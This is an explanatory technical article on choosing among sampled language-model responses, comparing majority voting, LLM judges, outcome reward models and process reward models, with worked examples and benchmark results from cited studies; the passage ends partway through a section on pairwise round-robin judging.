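# LLM judges, outcome reward models and process reward models for choosing among sampled responses

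## Sampling several responses and choosing one

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Developers take advantage of this by having the model write several responses and using a second procedure to pick the one that goes to the user. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers a question rather than during training. The model that writes the responses is the generator, and any model that scores or compares them is an evaluator. The benefit of this method depends heavily on how well the evaluator can tell a good response from a bad one.

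### Why samples differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one. If the program always picks the most probable token, the result is the greedy response. If it draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, two runs on the same prompt soon pick different tokens, and the rest of the text diverges because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

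A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Zero gives the greedy response, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tuned this setting for GPT-3 models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and found that zero worked best for a single guess and 0.7 for a hundred guesses. A higher temperature makes each guess less reliable, but it also makes the guesses more varied, which helps when there are a hundred of them.

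Take a small problem. A jacket costs €80. A shop raises the price by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. What does the jacket cost now? Suppose a generator writes three solutions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 25% of €80 is €20, so the raised price is €100. | 25% of €100 is €25. | €100 − €25 = €75. | €75 |
| Solution B | A rise of 25% and a cut of 25% cancel out. | So the price is still €80. | | €80 |
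| Solution C | 25% of €80 is €20, so the raised price is €100. | The cut is 25% as well, so it is €20 again. | €100 − €20 = €80. | €80 |

Only solution A is right. Solution B goes wrong in its first step, and solution C in its second, after a sound start.

### Ways of choosing

Best-of-N means sampling N complete responses and keeping the one that an evaluator ranks first. Many papers call it reranking.

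Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, needs no evaluator. A program extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common answer. Despite the name, the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. On the jacket problem, majority vote returns €80, which is wrong.

The oracle is a hypothetical perfect selector that picks a correct response whenever the generator has sampled one. Researchers compute its score from the answer key, counting a problem as solved if any of the N responses is correct. This score is also called coverage or pass@N. No real selector can beat it on the same set of responses. The oracle fails only when all N responses are wrong, and every other selector then fails too because it must return one of them. Sampling more responses can raise this upper bound.

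Three kinds of evaluator can be used to approach that bound. An LLM judge is a language model, prompted or fine-tuned, that gives its verdict as text, usually after a written evaluation. On the jacket problem, it might write that solution C takes the second 25% off the wrong price. An outcome reward model (ORM) maps a finished response to one number in a single pass, without writing anything. A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a number, so solution C could get a high number for its first step and a low one for its second.

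An evaluator can also choose among partial responses. In step-level beam search, the generator writes one step at a time and extends only the partial responses that the evaluator rates most promising. Such a search could drop solution B after one step, but it could not choose between solutions A and C until the second step, because their first steps are identical.

### Why a correct response is often present but not chosen

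If a generator solves a problem with probability s on each independent try, the chance that at least one of n tries is correct is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 0.1 and n = 32, that chance is about 97%, even though the generator fails on most tries. But if 30% of its samples reach the same wrong answer, that answer will very probably win a vote among the samples, and drawing more samples makes this more likely.

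Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, in general, the vote converges on the generator's most common answer as the number of samples grows. Its accuracy over a benchmark therefore converges on the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. They also tested voting on 500 competition maths problems, with 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, while the full set of samples included a correct answer for 88% of the problems. Voting is worth doing, but it fell 43 points short of what a perfect selector would have achieved. The generator is small and dates from 2024, so these percentages don't indicate how current models would perform, but the vote converges in the same way whatever the model's age.

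More recent work finds the same pattern outside maths. *ScaleDiag* (2026) covers four models that locate the right spot to click on a screen. An oracle over eight samples beat the greedy response by 5.1 to 11.0 points, but where the oracle succeeded and the greedy response failed, the correct spot often appeared only once or twice among the eight, so frequency is a poor signal there. Wrong answers also don't reliably differ from each other. In the planning tasks of *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), two different ways of generating candidates with Qwen3.5-9B led the vote to the same wrong plan on 14 of the 15 tasks where both votes failed. With GPT-4o-mini, a second procedure repeated only 5 of 22 wrong winners, so how persistent an error is depends on how varied the candidates are.

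An evaluator has an advantage over the vote because it reads the responses instead of only counting them. It can reject solution C for its second step, however many other samples give €80. But evaluators also make mistakes. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 responses per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the AIME 2025 maths competition. A single response scored 51.9% and the majority vote 66.6%, while best-of-32 with a small reward model that they trained reached only 60.8%. They point out that to beat the vote, an evaluator must agree with the majority where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. An evaluator can easily lose more by overruling correct majorities than it gains by overruling wrong ones.

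Selection sometimes works better. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, sampled eight attempts per task from GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and the oracle reached 79.0%. A selector that filtered the patches with language-model critics and then compared the remaining ones in pairs reached 76.4%. Of the tasks it still failed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight, so a better selector could have solved few of them. Further gains needed a better generator, because doubling the number of attempts to sixteen raised the oracle by only 0.2 points.

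### Normalized helpfulness

Accuracy alone says little about an evaluator. A score of 64% is poor if the greedy response already gets 63% and the oracle 95%, and excellent if the oracle stops at 65%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, therefore report what they call normalized helpfulness, the share of the gap between the greedy response and the oracle that an evaluator closes:

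h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

Each term is the accuracy over the whole dataset, or whatever other score the dataset uses. Suppose the greedy response is right on 60% of problems, the oracle on 85%, and the response that the judge selects on 64%. Then h = (64 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 4/25 = 0.16, so the judge achieves 16% of the gain that perfect selection would give. A judge that matched the oracle would have an h of 1.

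A negative h means that the judge's selections were less accurate than the greedy responses. If the judge had selected correct responses on only 55% of problems, h would be −5/25 = −0.2. The user would have done better to take the greedy response, which gives h = 0 without sampling several responses or judging them.

Negative values of h are easy to get, because random sampling tends to produce worse responses than greedy decoding. Zhou and colleagues give their judges ten candidates per problem, the greedy response and nine samples at temperature 1.0. For Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest problems of the MATH dataset, the greedy response scored 24.70%, a random pick from the ten 21.98%, the majority vote 33.08% and the oracle 53.47%. The formula gives the random pick an h of about −0.09 and the majority vote about 0.29. A judge with h = 0 on this task is therefore better than a random pick but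 much worse than majority voting, which uses no judge.

The measure h is less reliable when the gap between greedy decoding and the oracle is narrow. On GSM8K, a set of grade school math problems, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 95.68% with greedy decoding, against 97.88% for the oracle. The gap is about 29 problems out of 1,319, so choosing the correct answer on three more or three fewer problems changes h by about 0.1. An average over datasets gives this value of h the same weight as one based on a gap of hundreds of problems.

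Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a fraction of the same form, which they call "oracle-gap recovery", and report 78.3% for their software tasks. Their baseline is a single sampled attempt instead of the greedy response. When sampled responses are weaker than greedy ones, as in the Llama figures above, oracle-gap recovery is higher than h on the same data.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers often test evaluators without having them select from a pool of responses. In the simplest such test, the evaluator is given fixed pairs of responses in which one is better than the other, and its score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better one. A reward model counts as preferring the response it scores higher. RewardBench, a collection of such pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, became the standard test of this kind, and by 2025 the top models exceeded 95% on it.

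Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) designed the pairs in *JudgeBench* to be harder. They sampled several responses per question from GPT-4o and kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly. This gave 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, across knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so differences in style give a judge little help. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit if it contradicts itself. As a judge, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, did only slightly better than guessing.

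*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an evaluator can find the first wrong step in a solution. It contains 3,400 step-by-step maths solutions, and experts marked the earliest wrong step in each or recorded that there was none. For solution C of the jacket problem, the evaluator should answer "step 2". The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on the flawed solutions and b on the sound ones: F1 = 2ab/(a + b). An evaluator that approves every solution has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is zero. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports F1 on this benchmark.

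Finding the wrong step is a different skill from finding the right answer, because a solution can reach the right answer by wrong steps. Someone who took 25% of €80 to be €15, raised the price to €95 and then subtracted €20 would arrive at the right answer, €75. A best-of-N test that checks only final answers would count this as a success, but ProcessBench would count it as an error in step 1. Such cases are common on hard problems. Among the solutions Zheng and colleagues collected that had correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

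Normalized helpfulness (h) measures whether the selected response is better, which is what a user of best-of-N cares about, but it doesn't directly measure either of these skills. The result depends on the generator as well as the evaluator, so Zheng and colleagues consider best-of-N an unreliable test of how well a PRM assesses individual steps. Pair accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well a judge selects. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the judge Skywork-Critic are only 4 points apart on RewardBench, but in best-of-N selection Zhou and colleagues measured an average h of 0.039 for the smaller and 0.177 for the larger. They suspect that RewardBench is easier because its pairs come from different generators, so formatting and style can give the better response away. In best-of-N, all the candidates come from one generator. Scores on the two benchmarks broadly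 rise together, so pair accuracy is some evidence of selecting ability, but weak evidence for choosing between two good judges.

### History

Reward models and LLM judges have separate origins. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released the GSM8K maths problems and trained verifiers, an early form of ORM, on them. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label. At test time the verifier chose among 100 new solutions to each problem. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Accuracy began to fall with more than 400 candidates, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

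In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on some 800,000 solution steps that human labellers had marked positive, negative or neutral. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a sample of MATH test problems. Their outcome reward model did slightly better than majority vote, and the PRM clearly beat both. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, came close to 100% with enough samples, but majority vote and reward-model selection stopped improving before 100 samples.

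LLM judges began as tools for grading chatbots, because requests such as "write an engaging travel blog post" had no answer key and human raters were slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare chatbot responses and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It was weaker at judging maths. On ten maths questions, each judged with the two responses in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and it could go wrong even on problems it solved correctly when asked directly. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to 3 in 20, but a best-of-N judge has no reference solution, because anyone who had a trustworthy one would not need to choose among samples. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested ten fine-tuned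 judges as selectors for eight generators on maths, code and instruction following, and compared them with reward models.

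## How each kind of evaluator produces a score

For solution C of the jacket problem, which takes off €20 instead of €25, an ORM returns one number, a PRM returns three, and a judge writes an evaluation and a verdict. All three usually start as pretrained language models. They differ in their output layer and training labels.

An ordinary language model computes a vector (a list of numbers) at each token of its input. Its last layer, the language modeling head, maps that vector to a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

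### Outcome reward models

An ORM takes a problem followed by a finished solution as input. Developers typically replace the language modeling head with a small network that has a single output. Montgomery and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a two-layer network. The score is usually the network's output at the last token, because that is the only token where the model's vector can reflect the whole solution.

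Cobbe and colleagues kept the original head instead. They reserved one special token in the vocabulary and used its logit, shifted and scaled by two learned parameters, as the score. The rest of the head could still predict text, so they trained the verifier to model the solutions and grade them at the same time, which worked better than training it only to grade.

The labels come from the answer key. A program gives a solution the label y = 1 if its final answer is right and y = 0 if not. The head's output z passes through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which gives a score r between 0 and 1. The usual training loss is cross-entropy:

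loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each solution. Solution C has y = 0, so its loss is −log(1 − r). A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11. If the model can't distinguish the solutions in a group, it gives them all the same score r. Its average loss on them is lowest when r equals the share that are correct, so r works as an estimated probability of correctness.

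The other common loss compares responses in pairs. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. For a better response with score r⁺ and a worse one with score r⁻, both now unbounded numbers, it is

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

The loss is 0.20 if a correct solution scores 2.0 and an incorrect one scores 0.5, and 1.70 if the scores are swapped. Montgomery and colleagues averaged this loss over every pair of correct and incorrect responses in a batch. They collected one solution per problem from each of ten language models and discarded problems that all ten solved or all ten failed, because these provided no such pairs.

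Adding 10 to every score would leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so Montgomery and colleagues kept the scores near zero by adding a small penalty on their squares. The resulting scores can rank responses, which is all best-of-N requires, but they aren't probabilities, so a cut-off such as 0.5 means nothing. The pairwise loss also works where no answer key exists. If people have recorded which of two travel blog posts they prefer, a developer can train on that preference directly.

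A known flaw of answer-key labels is that a solution that reaches €75 by wrong steps still gets y = 1. Cobbe and colleagues tried to make their verifier's scores reflect the reasoning by training it to predict the outcome after every token, instead of only at the end. This version learned more slowly but ended up better, while the end-only version soon overfitted. Heavy dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) removed most of the difference. Lightman and colleagues also trained their ORM with the same label on every token of a solution, and used only the last token's score at test time. An ORM trained this way could also output a score after each step, but a PRM is trained with a separate label for each step.

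### Process reward models

A PRM needs a solution that is already split into steps. Many developers split at blank lines. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on a new line. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* (2025) used a language model to insert the step boundaries, because some responses, such as code, have no reliable paragraph breaks.

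The PRM then processes the whole solution in one pass, and a program reads a score at the last token of each step. Information in these networks flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the score for step 2 can't depend on step 3. For solution C, a good PRM might give 0.96, 0.12 and 0.10. The output layer can again be a new head. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses one. Lightman and colleagues kept the language modeling head and trained it to predict a label token after each step, so they didn't have to change the architecture.

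The loss is the ORM's cross-entropy, applied to each step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write it for one solution as

loss = (1/T′) × [ℓ(r₁, z₁) + ℓ(r₂, z₂) + … + ℓ(r_T′, z_T′)]

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy above, r_t is the score of step t, and z_t is its label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. T′ is the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if none is wrong. For solution C, T′ = 2, so step 3 is not used in training.

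Stopping at the first mistake avoids having to label later steps that are hard to classify. Step 3 of solution C, for example, correctly subtracts €20 from €100 to get €80, but the €20 is wrong, so either label would be defensible. Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for stopping there. It kept the labelling work per solution close to that of judging the whole solution without an answer key. It also made the comparison with ORMs fairer, because the PRM's only extra information was the location of the first error.

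Step labels can come from people, from rollouts or from another model.

Lightman and colleagues gave the people labelling their PRM's training data the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. They mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM had scored highly, because a PRM learns little from mistakes it already detects. In a smaller simulation that used a large PRM in place of the labellers, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made the data 2.6 times as efficient.

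**Rollouts.** *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human labellers by counting a step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from it. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and a program checks the answers. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does.

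Suppose six of eight completions from step 1 of solution C reach €75, but only one of eight from step 2 does, by going back and correcting the €20. The soft labels are 0.75 and 0.125, and the hard labels are both 1. Step 2 is wrong but still gets a hard label of 1, while the soft label for step 1 is only 0.75 even though the step is sound. On a hard problem, a correct step can also be labelled 0 if the completer fails all eight times from it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried requiring more successes for a hard label of 1, and results got worse as the threshold rose.

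Sampling eight completions from each of ten steps takes 80 completions for one solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. The search starts in the middle of the solution. If no completion from there succeeds, the first error is very probably in the first half, so the search continues there. Otherwise it moves to the second half. A ten-step solution then needs completions from only three or four steps.

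A language model can also check and label each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for this and compared the three label sources by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. Best-of-8 accuracy is averaged over seven test sets.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
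| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The label sources rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The best-of-8 scores differ by only about a point, and all three PRMs fell short of the majority vote at 66.2%, so these differences are weak evidence on their own. The differences in finding the first wrong step are large, and human labels did best with less than a third of the data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a rollout label records whether the answer is likely to come out right, which is what a best-of-N test rewards, while a human label records whether the step itself is right.

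They then combined two of the sources by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the labelling model agreed on where its first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all of the labelling model's data. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%, this time above the majority vote.

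### Combining step scores

Best-of-N needs one number per response, so a PRM's step scores have to become one. There are four common rules. The minimum takes the lowest step score, the product multiplies them all, the mean averages them, and the last-step rule ignores every score but the final one. Here are two five-step responses to the same problem:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
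|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | **0.80** | 0.37 | 0.82 | **0.90** |
| Response Q | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | **0.44** | **0.86** | 0.85 |

Response Q has one doubtful step among four that look good, while response P has mild doubt in nearly every step. The minimum and the last step select P, and the product and the mean select Q. The minimum penalizes Q for its single weak step. The product accumulates P's small doubts until they outweigh Q's weak step. The mean penalizes an isolated error least, which is a strange property for a test of mathematical reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

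Multiplying the step scores has the clearest justification. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. Training only up to the first wrong step fits this interpretation, because the PRM then learns only from steps whose earlier steps were all right. But every extra step lowers the product. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, and ten give 0.60. Lightman and colleagues used the product and noted a slight bias against longer solutions.

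This reasoning fails for a PRM trained on rollouts. Its score at each step already estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, so multiplying the scores counts the same doubt several times. The last score draws on the most information, so it should be the score for the whole response. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that using the last score worked poorly with PRMs trained on human labels and much better with PRMs trained on rollouts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern across several PRMs, and the product and the minimum did better than the last score when the labels came from people or a judge.

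The effect of this choice varies between studies. With Lightman and colleagues' PRM, selecting by the product solved 78.2% of problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%. Lee and colleagues report only marginal differences among all four rules, with the minimum slightly ahead. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step with the product for several generators and found average gaps of zero to one point. Researchers have not settled on one rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for those that output other real-valued scores, following the papers that introduced each.

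A PRM can also behave like an ORM without being designed to. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. Under the minimum rule, such a PRM often ranks responses by their answers, regardless of the scores for earlier steps.

### Turning a judge's verdict into a score

A judge keeps its language modeling head, so it outputs text. Its prompt contains the criteria, the problem and the response. Some prompts instead contain two responses or a whole list, and the judge picks the best one. For solution C, the judge might point out the wrong cut and then answer "No" when asked whether the solution is correct.

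A bare "Yes" or "No" is a poor basis for ranking. If 12 of 32 responses get a "Yes", the judge has left a twelve-way tie. But the model computed a probability for every token before the program picked one, and those probabilities contain more information than the word itself:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If an LLM judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.63 and "No" 0.27, with all other tokens sharing the remaining 0.10, the score is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. Applying the sigmoid to the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit gives the same value, so the final calculation has the same form as in an ORM. Unlike an ORM, a judge can write an evaluation first and condition the score on it.

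The vocabulary may include "Yes", "yes" and "YES" as separate tokens, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sums the probabilities of all variants of each answer before dividing. Commercial services may return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, or for none. If they return none, the user has to rely on the verdict alone.

Judges that give ratings, say from 1 to 5, have the same problem with ties. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and another a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. The most probable rating is 4 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends using the expected rating, and proves that it preserves differences that the most probable rating can erase.

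The program also has to read the probabilities after the evaluation. Reading them at the judge's first token takes much less computation, since the judge writes nothing, but many judges don't start with a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. Three Qwen3 judges started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs, the choice read from the first token flipped 89.7% of the time when the two responses swapped places, so it mostly reflected their order. The choice read after the evaluation flipped 47.5% of the time. However, the judges' overall accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so the shortcut is a bigger problem for measuring a judge's bias than for selecting responses.

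### Averaging several evaluations

The evaluation a judge writes tends to determine its verdict. Once the judge has written that step 2 is wrong, "No" is almost certain, and the score is close to 0. If the judge had missed the error, the score would be close to 1. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which evaluation the judge will write, and a single score doesn't reflect it.

The remedy is to sample M evaluations of the same response at a temperature above zero and average their scores:

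score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

where p_i is the "Yes" score after evaluation i. If four evaluations give 0.97, 0.99, 0.04 and 0.96, the average is 0.74. One of the four found a problem, and the response now ranks below one that passed all four checks. As M grows, the average converges on the judge's expected score, and the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many evaluations. Papers often call this procedure majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting votes.

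*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares a conventional ORM with a trained judge whose scores are averaged over 32 evaluations. In one word problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. A solution overlooks "each" and puts the bundle at $8. The ORM gave this solution 0.999, and the judge gave it 0.0015. On a harder algebra problem, where the solution simplified a fraction wrongly, the ORM gave 0.827 and the judge 0.438. The judge's second score is well above zero, which suggests that many of the 32 evaluations missed the mistake. Averaging helps when the judge catches an error some of the time. If it makes the same misreading in every evaluation, adding more evaluations only makes the wrong score more stable.

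ORMs and PRMs can't benefit from this, because the same input always gives the same score.

### Prompted judges, preference-tuned judges and generative verifiers

The simplest judge is an off-the-shelf language model with a prompt. It needs no training data, and the user can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions, for example to put brevity above detail. But the results depend on the wording. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, to check maths solutions. Slight changes to the instructions moved F1 by up to 3 or 4 points. Many evaluations also ended without a verdict that a program could extract. Some judges began solving the problem themselves, and others repeated text until they ran out of tokens.

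Preference-tuned judges are further trained on examples of judging. Each example typically contains two responses and a label recording which one people, or a stronger model, preferred. Skywork-Critic, whose two sizes differed so much in best-of-N selection, is one such judge. Some of these judges can both rate a single response and compare two, and for those Zhou and colleagues report whichever method selects better. A preference label records which response is better but not whether either is correct, so one of two wrong maths solutions can still be labelled as preferred.

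Generative verifiers learn from correctness labels, like ORMs, but write an evaluation before scoring, like judges. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues introduced the first, GenRM, in *Generative Verifiers*. In the simplest version, a developer fine-tunes a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with one token and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, so no new head is necessary. In the full version, the model writes a step-by-step check before answering the same question.

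Training the full version requires written checks, which answer keys don't contain, so Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had a language model write them and kept only those whose verdict matched the known label. Lee and colleagues call this consensus filtering. (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues use the same term for keeping solutions on which rollouts and a labelling model agree, as described above.) Solution C is labelled incorrect, so the filter discards any generated check of it that ends in "Yes" and adds those that end in "No" to the training set in full.

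The filter tests only the verdict, not the reasoning, so when there are two possible verdicts, a guess passes half the time. Suppose 60% of the checks reach the right verdict by sound reasoning and the other 40% are guesses. The filter keeps all of the sound checks and half of the guesses, so a quarter of the surviving checks are lucky guesses. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that checks filtered this way were still often poor. They got better checks by giving the model that wrote them a reference solution, which could be any generated solution with the right final answer. The verifier never sees a reference solution, in training or in use. Training on several checks per solution also helped, perhaps because errors in individual checks partly cancel out. For judges that give a verdict on every step, Khalifa and colleagues use a stricter filter, which keeps a check only if all its step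 verdicts match human labels.

GenRM training also mixed in correct solutions as examples to imitate, with a weight λ:

total loss = loss on checks + λ × loss on correct solutions

Training a model to write solutions as well as check them improved its checking on every task, although too large a share of solutions in the training data made its checking worse. An ORM with its language modeling head removed can't be trained to do both.

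GenRM used a 9-billion-parameter verifier to choose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, raising the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, which the verifier had not been trained on, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%. The one-token version did about as well as a conventional ORM or slightly better, so most of the advantage came from writing out the check rather than from replacing the head with a token.

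The trained verifiers also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro as a prompted judge, even though Gemini had generated their training data and was more capable. But a prompted judge can do as well as a trained one. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* prompted a later reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to check one step at a time, without training it for the task. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 78.6, compared with 78.3 for a trained 72-billion-parameter PRM. Sampling several evaluations per step raised the prompted model's F1 to 82.8. Training on checks matters most for models that don't already check well when prompted.

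The last column of the table below covers changes that work without retraining. A generative verifier accepts a new prompt, but it was trained only to judge whether a solution is correct, so there is little reason to expect it to apply other criteria well.

| Evaluator | Output | Training labels | Can more compute go into one response? | Can a prompt change the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | One number | Correct or incorrect final answers, or preferences between responses | No | No |
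| PRM | One number per step | Right or wrong steps, from people, rollouts or another model | No | No |
| Prompted judge | Written evaluation and verdict | None for judging | Yes, by longer or repeated evaluations | Yes |
| Preference-tuned judge | Verdict, usually with an evaluation | Preferences between responses | Yes, if it writes evaluations | Partly, depending on the variety of its training prompts |
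| Generative outcome verifier | Written check and one verdict | Correct or incorrect final answers, plus filtered checks | Yes | Hardly |
| Generative process verifier | Written check and a verdict per step | Right or wrong steps, plus filtered checks | Yes | Hardly |

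## Turning a judge's verdicts into a ranking

An ORM gives every response a number, so a program only has to sort the responses by score. A judge may give a rating, such as 4 out of 5, or pick the better of two responses, and a program has to combine many of these verdicts into one choice. The method of combining them affects how good the choice is and how many times the judge has to run.

| Procedure | Question to the judge | Calls for N responses | Calls for N = 10 |
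|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | How good is this response? | N | 10 |
| Pairwise round-robin | Which of these two is better? | N(N − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Round-robin with every pair in both orders | Which of these two is better? | N(N − 1) | 90 |
| Knockout tournament | Which of these two is better? | N − 1 | 9 |
| Listwise selection | Which of these is best? | 1, if all the responses fit in one prompt | 1 |

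### Pointwise ratings

In pointwise judging, the judge rates one response at a time, typically with a whole number from 1 to 5, and a program keeps the response with the highest rating. The calls can run in parallel because no rating depends on another. But with only five possible ratings, any set of ten responses will include ties, and when responses tie for the highest rating, the ratings don't determine which one to keep.

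Zhou and colleagues found in JETTS, their benchmark of judges as selectors, that judges often gave a 4 or a 5 to a large share of the ten responses. The most lenient judges rated all ten equally high. Breaking such a tie at random is equivalent to picking a response at random without the judge.

Suppose three of the ten responses share the top rating, and their correctness values are 1, 0 and 1. The judge scores 1 on this problem if the tie-break picks a correct response and 0 if it picks the incorrect one, so random tie-breaking gives an average of 2/3. Zhou and colleagues calculated the worst, best and average scores for every problem and found that a judge's result could range from extremely poor to nearly as good as the oracle's, depending on how ties were broken. The average is the fair figure, since always breaking ties correctly would require knowing which responses are right.

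A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt got the same rating in about 67% of comparisons, and for 99% of prompts at least two responses shared the top rating. Selecting by these ratings achieved 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have given over a random pick. (This measure, which Landesberg calls recovery, resembles normalized helpfulness but starts from a random pick instead of the greedy response.)

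The same ratings looked better on a more common measure: their correlation with reference scores was 0.47 over the whole dataset. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get bad ones, so a judge whose ratings reflect this can correlate well with the reference scores even if it can't tell the responses to any one prompt apart. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

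Recalibrating the ratings can't fix this, because a formula that maps each rating to a new value gives equal ratings the same new value. When Landesberg recalibrated the ratings of five judges, recovery hardly changed. Adding response length to the formula broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points on average, but the judges' preferences then agreed less often with the reference scores.

A stronger judge can greatly improve pointwise rating. On 500 of the prompts, recovery across the five judges ranged from 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% with GPT-5.2.

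### Pairwise round-robin

In a round-robin, the judge compares every response with every other. The winner of each comparison gets one point, and the response with the most points is selected. Ten responses form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.

Judges often show position bias, which means they favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, which doubled the number of calls to 90. A response that won both times got one point. If the judge changed its choice, each response got half a point.

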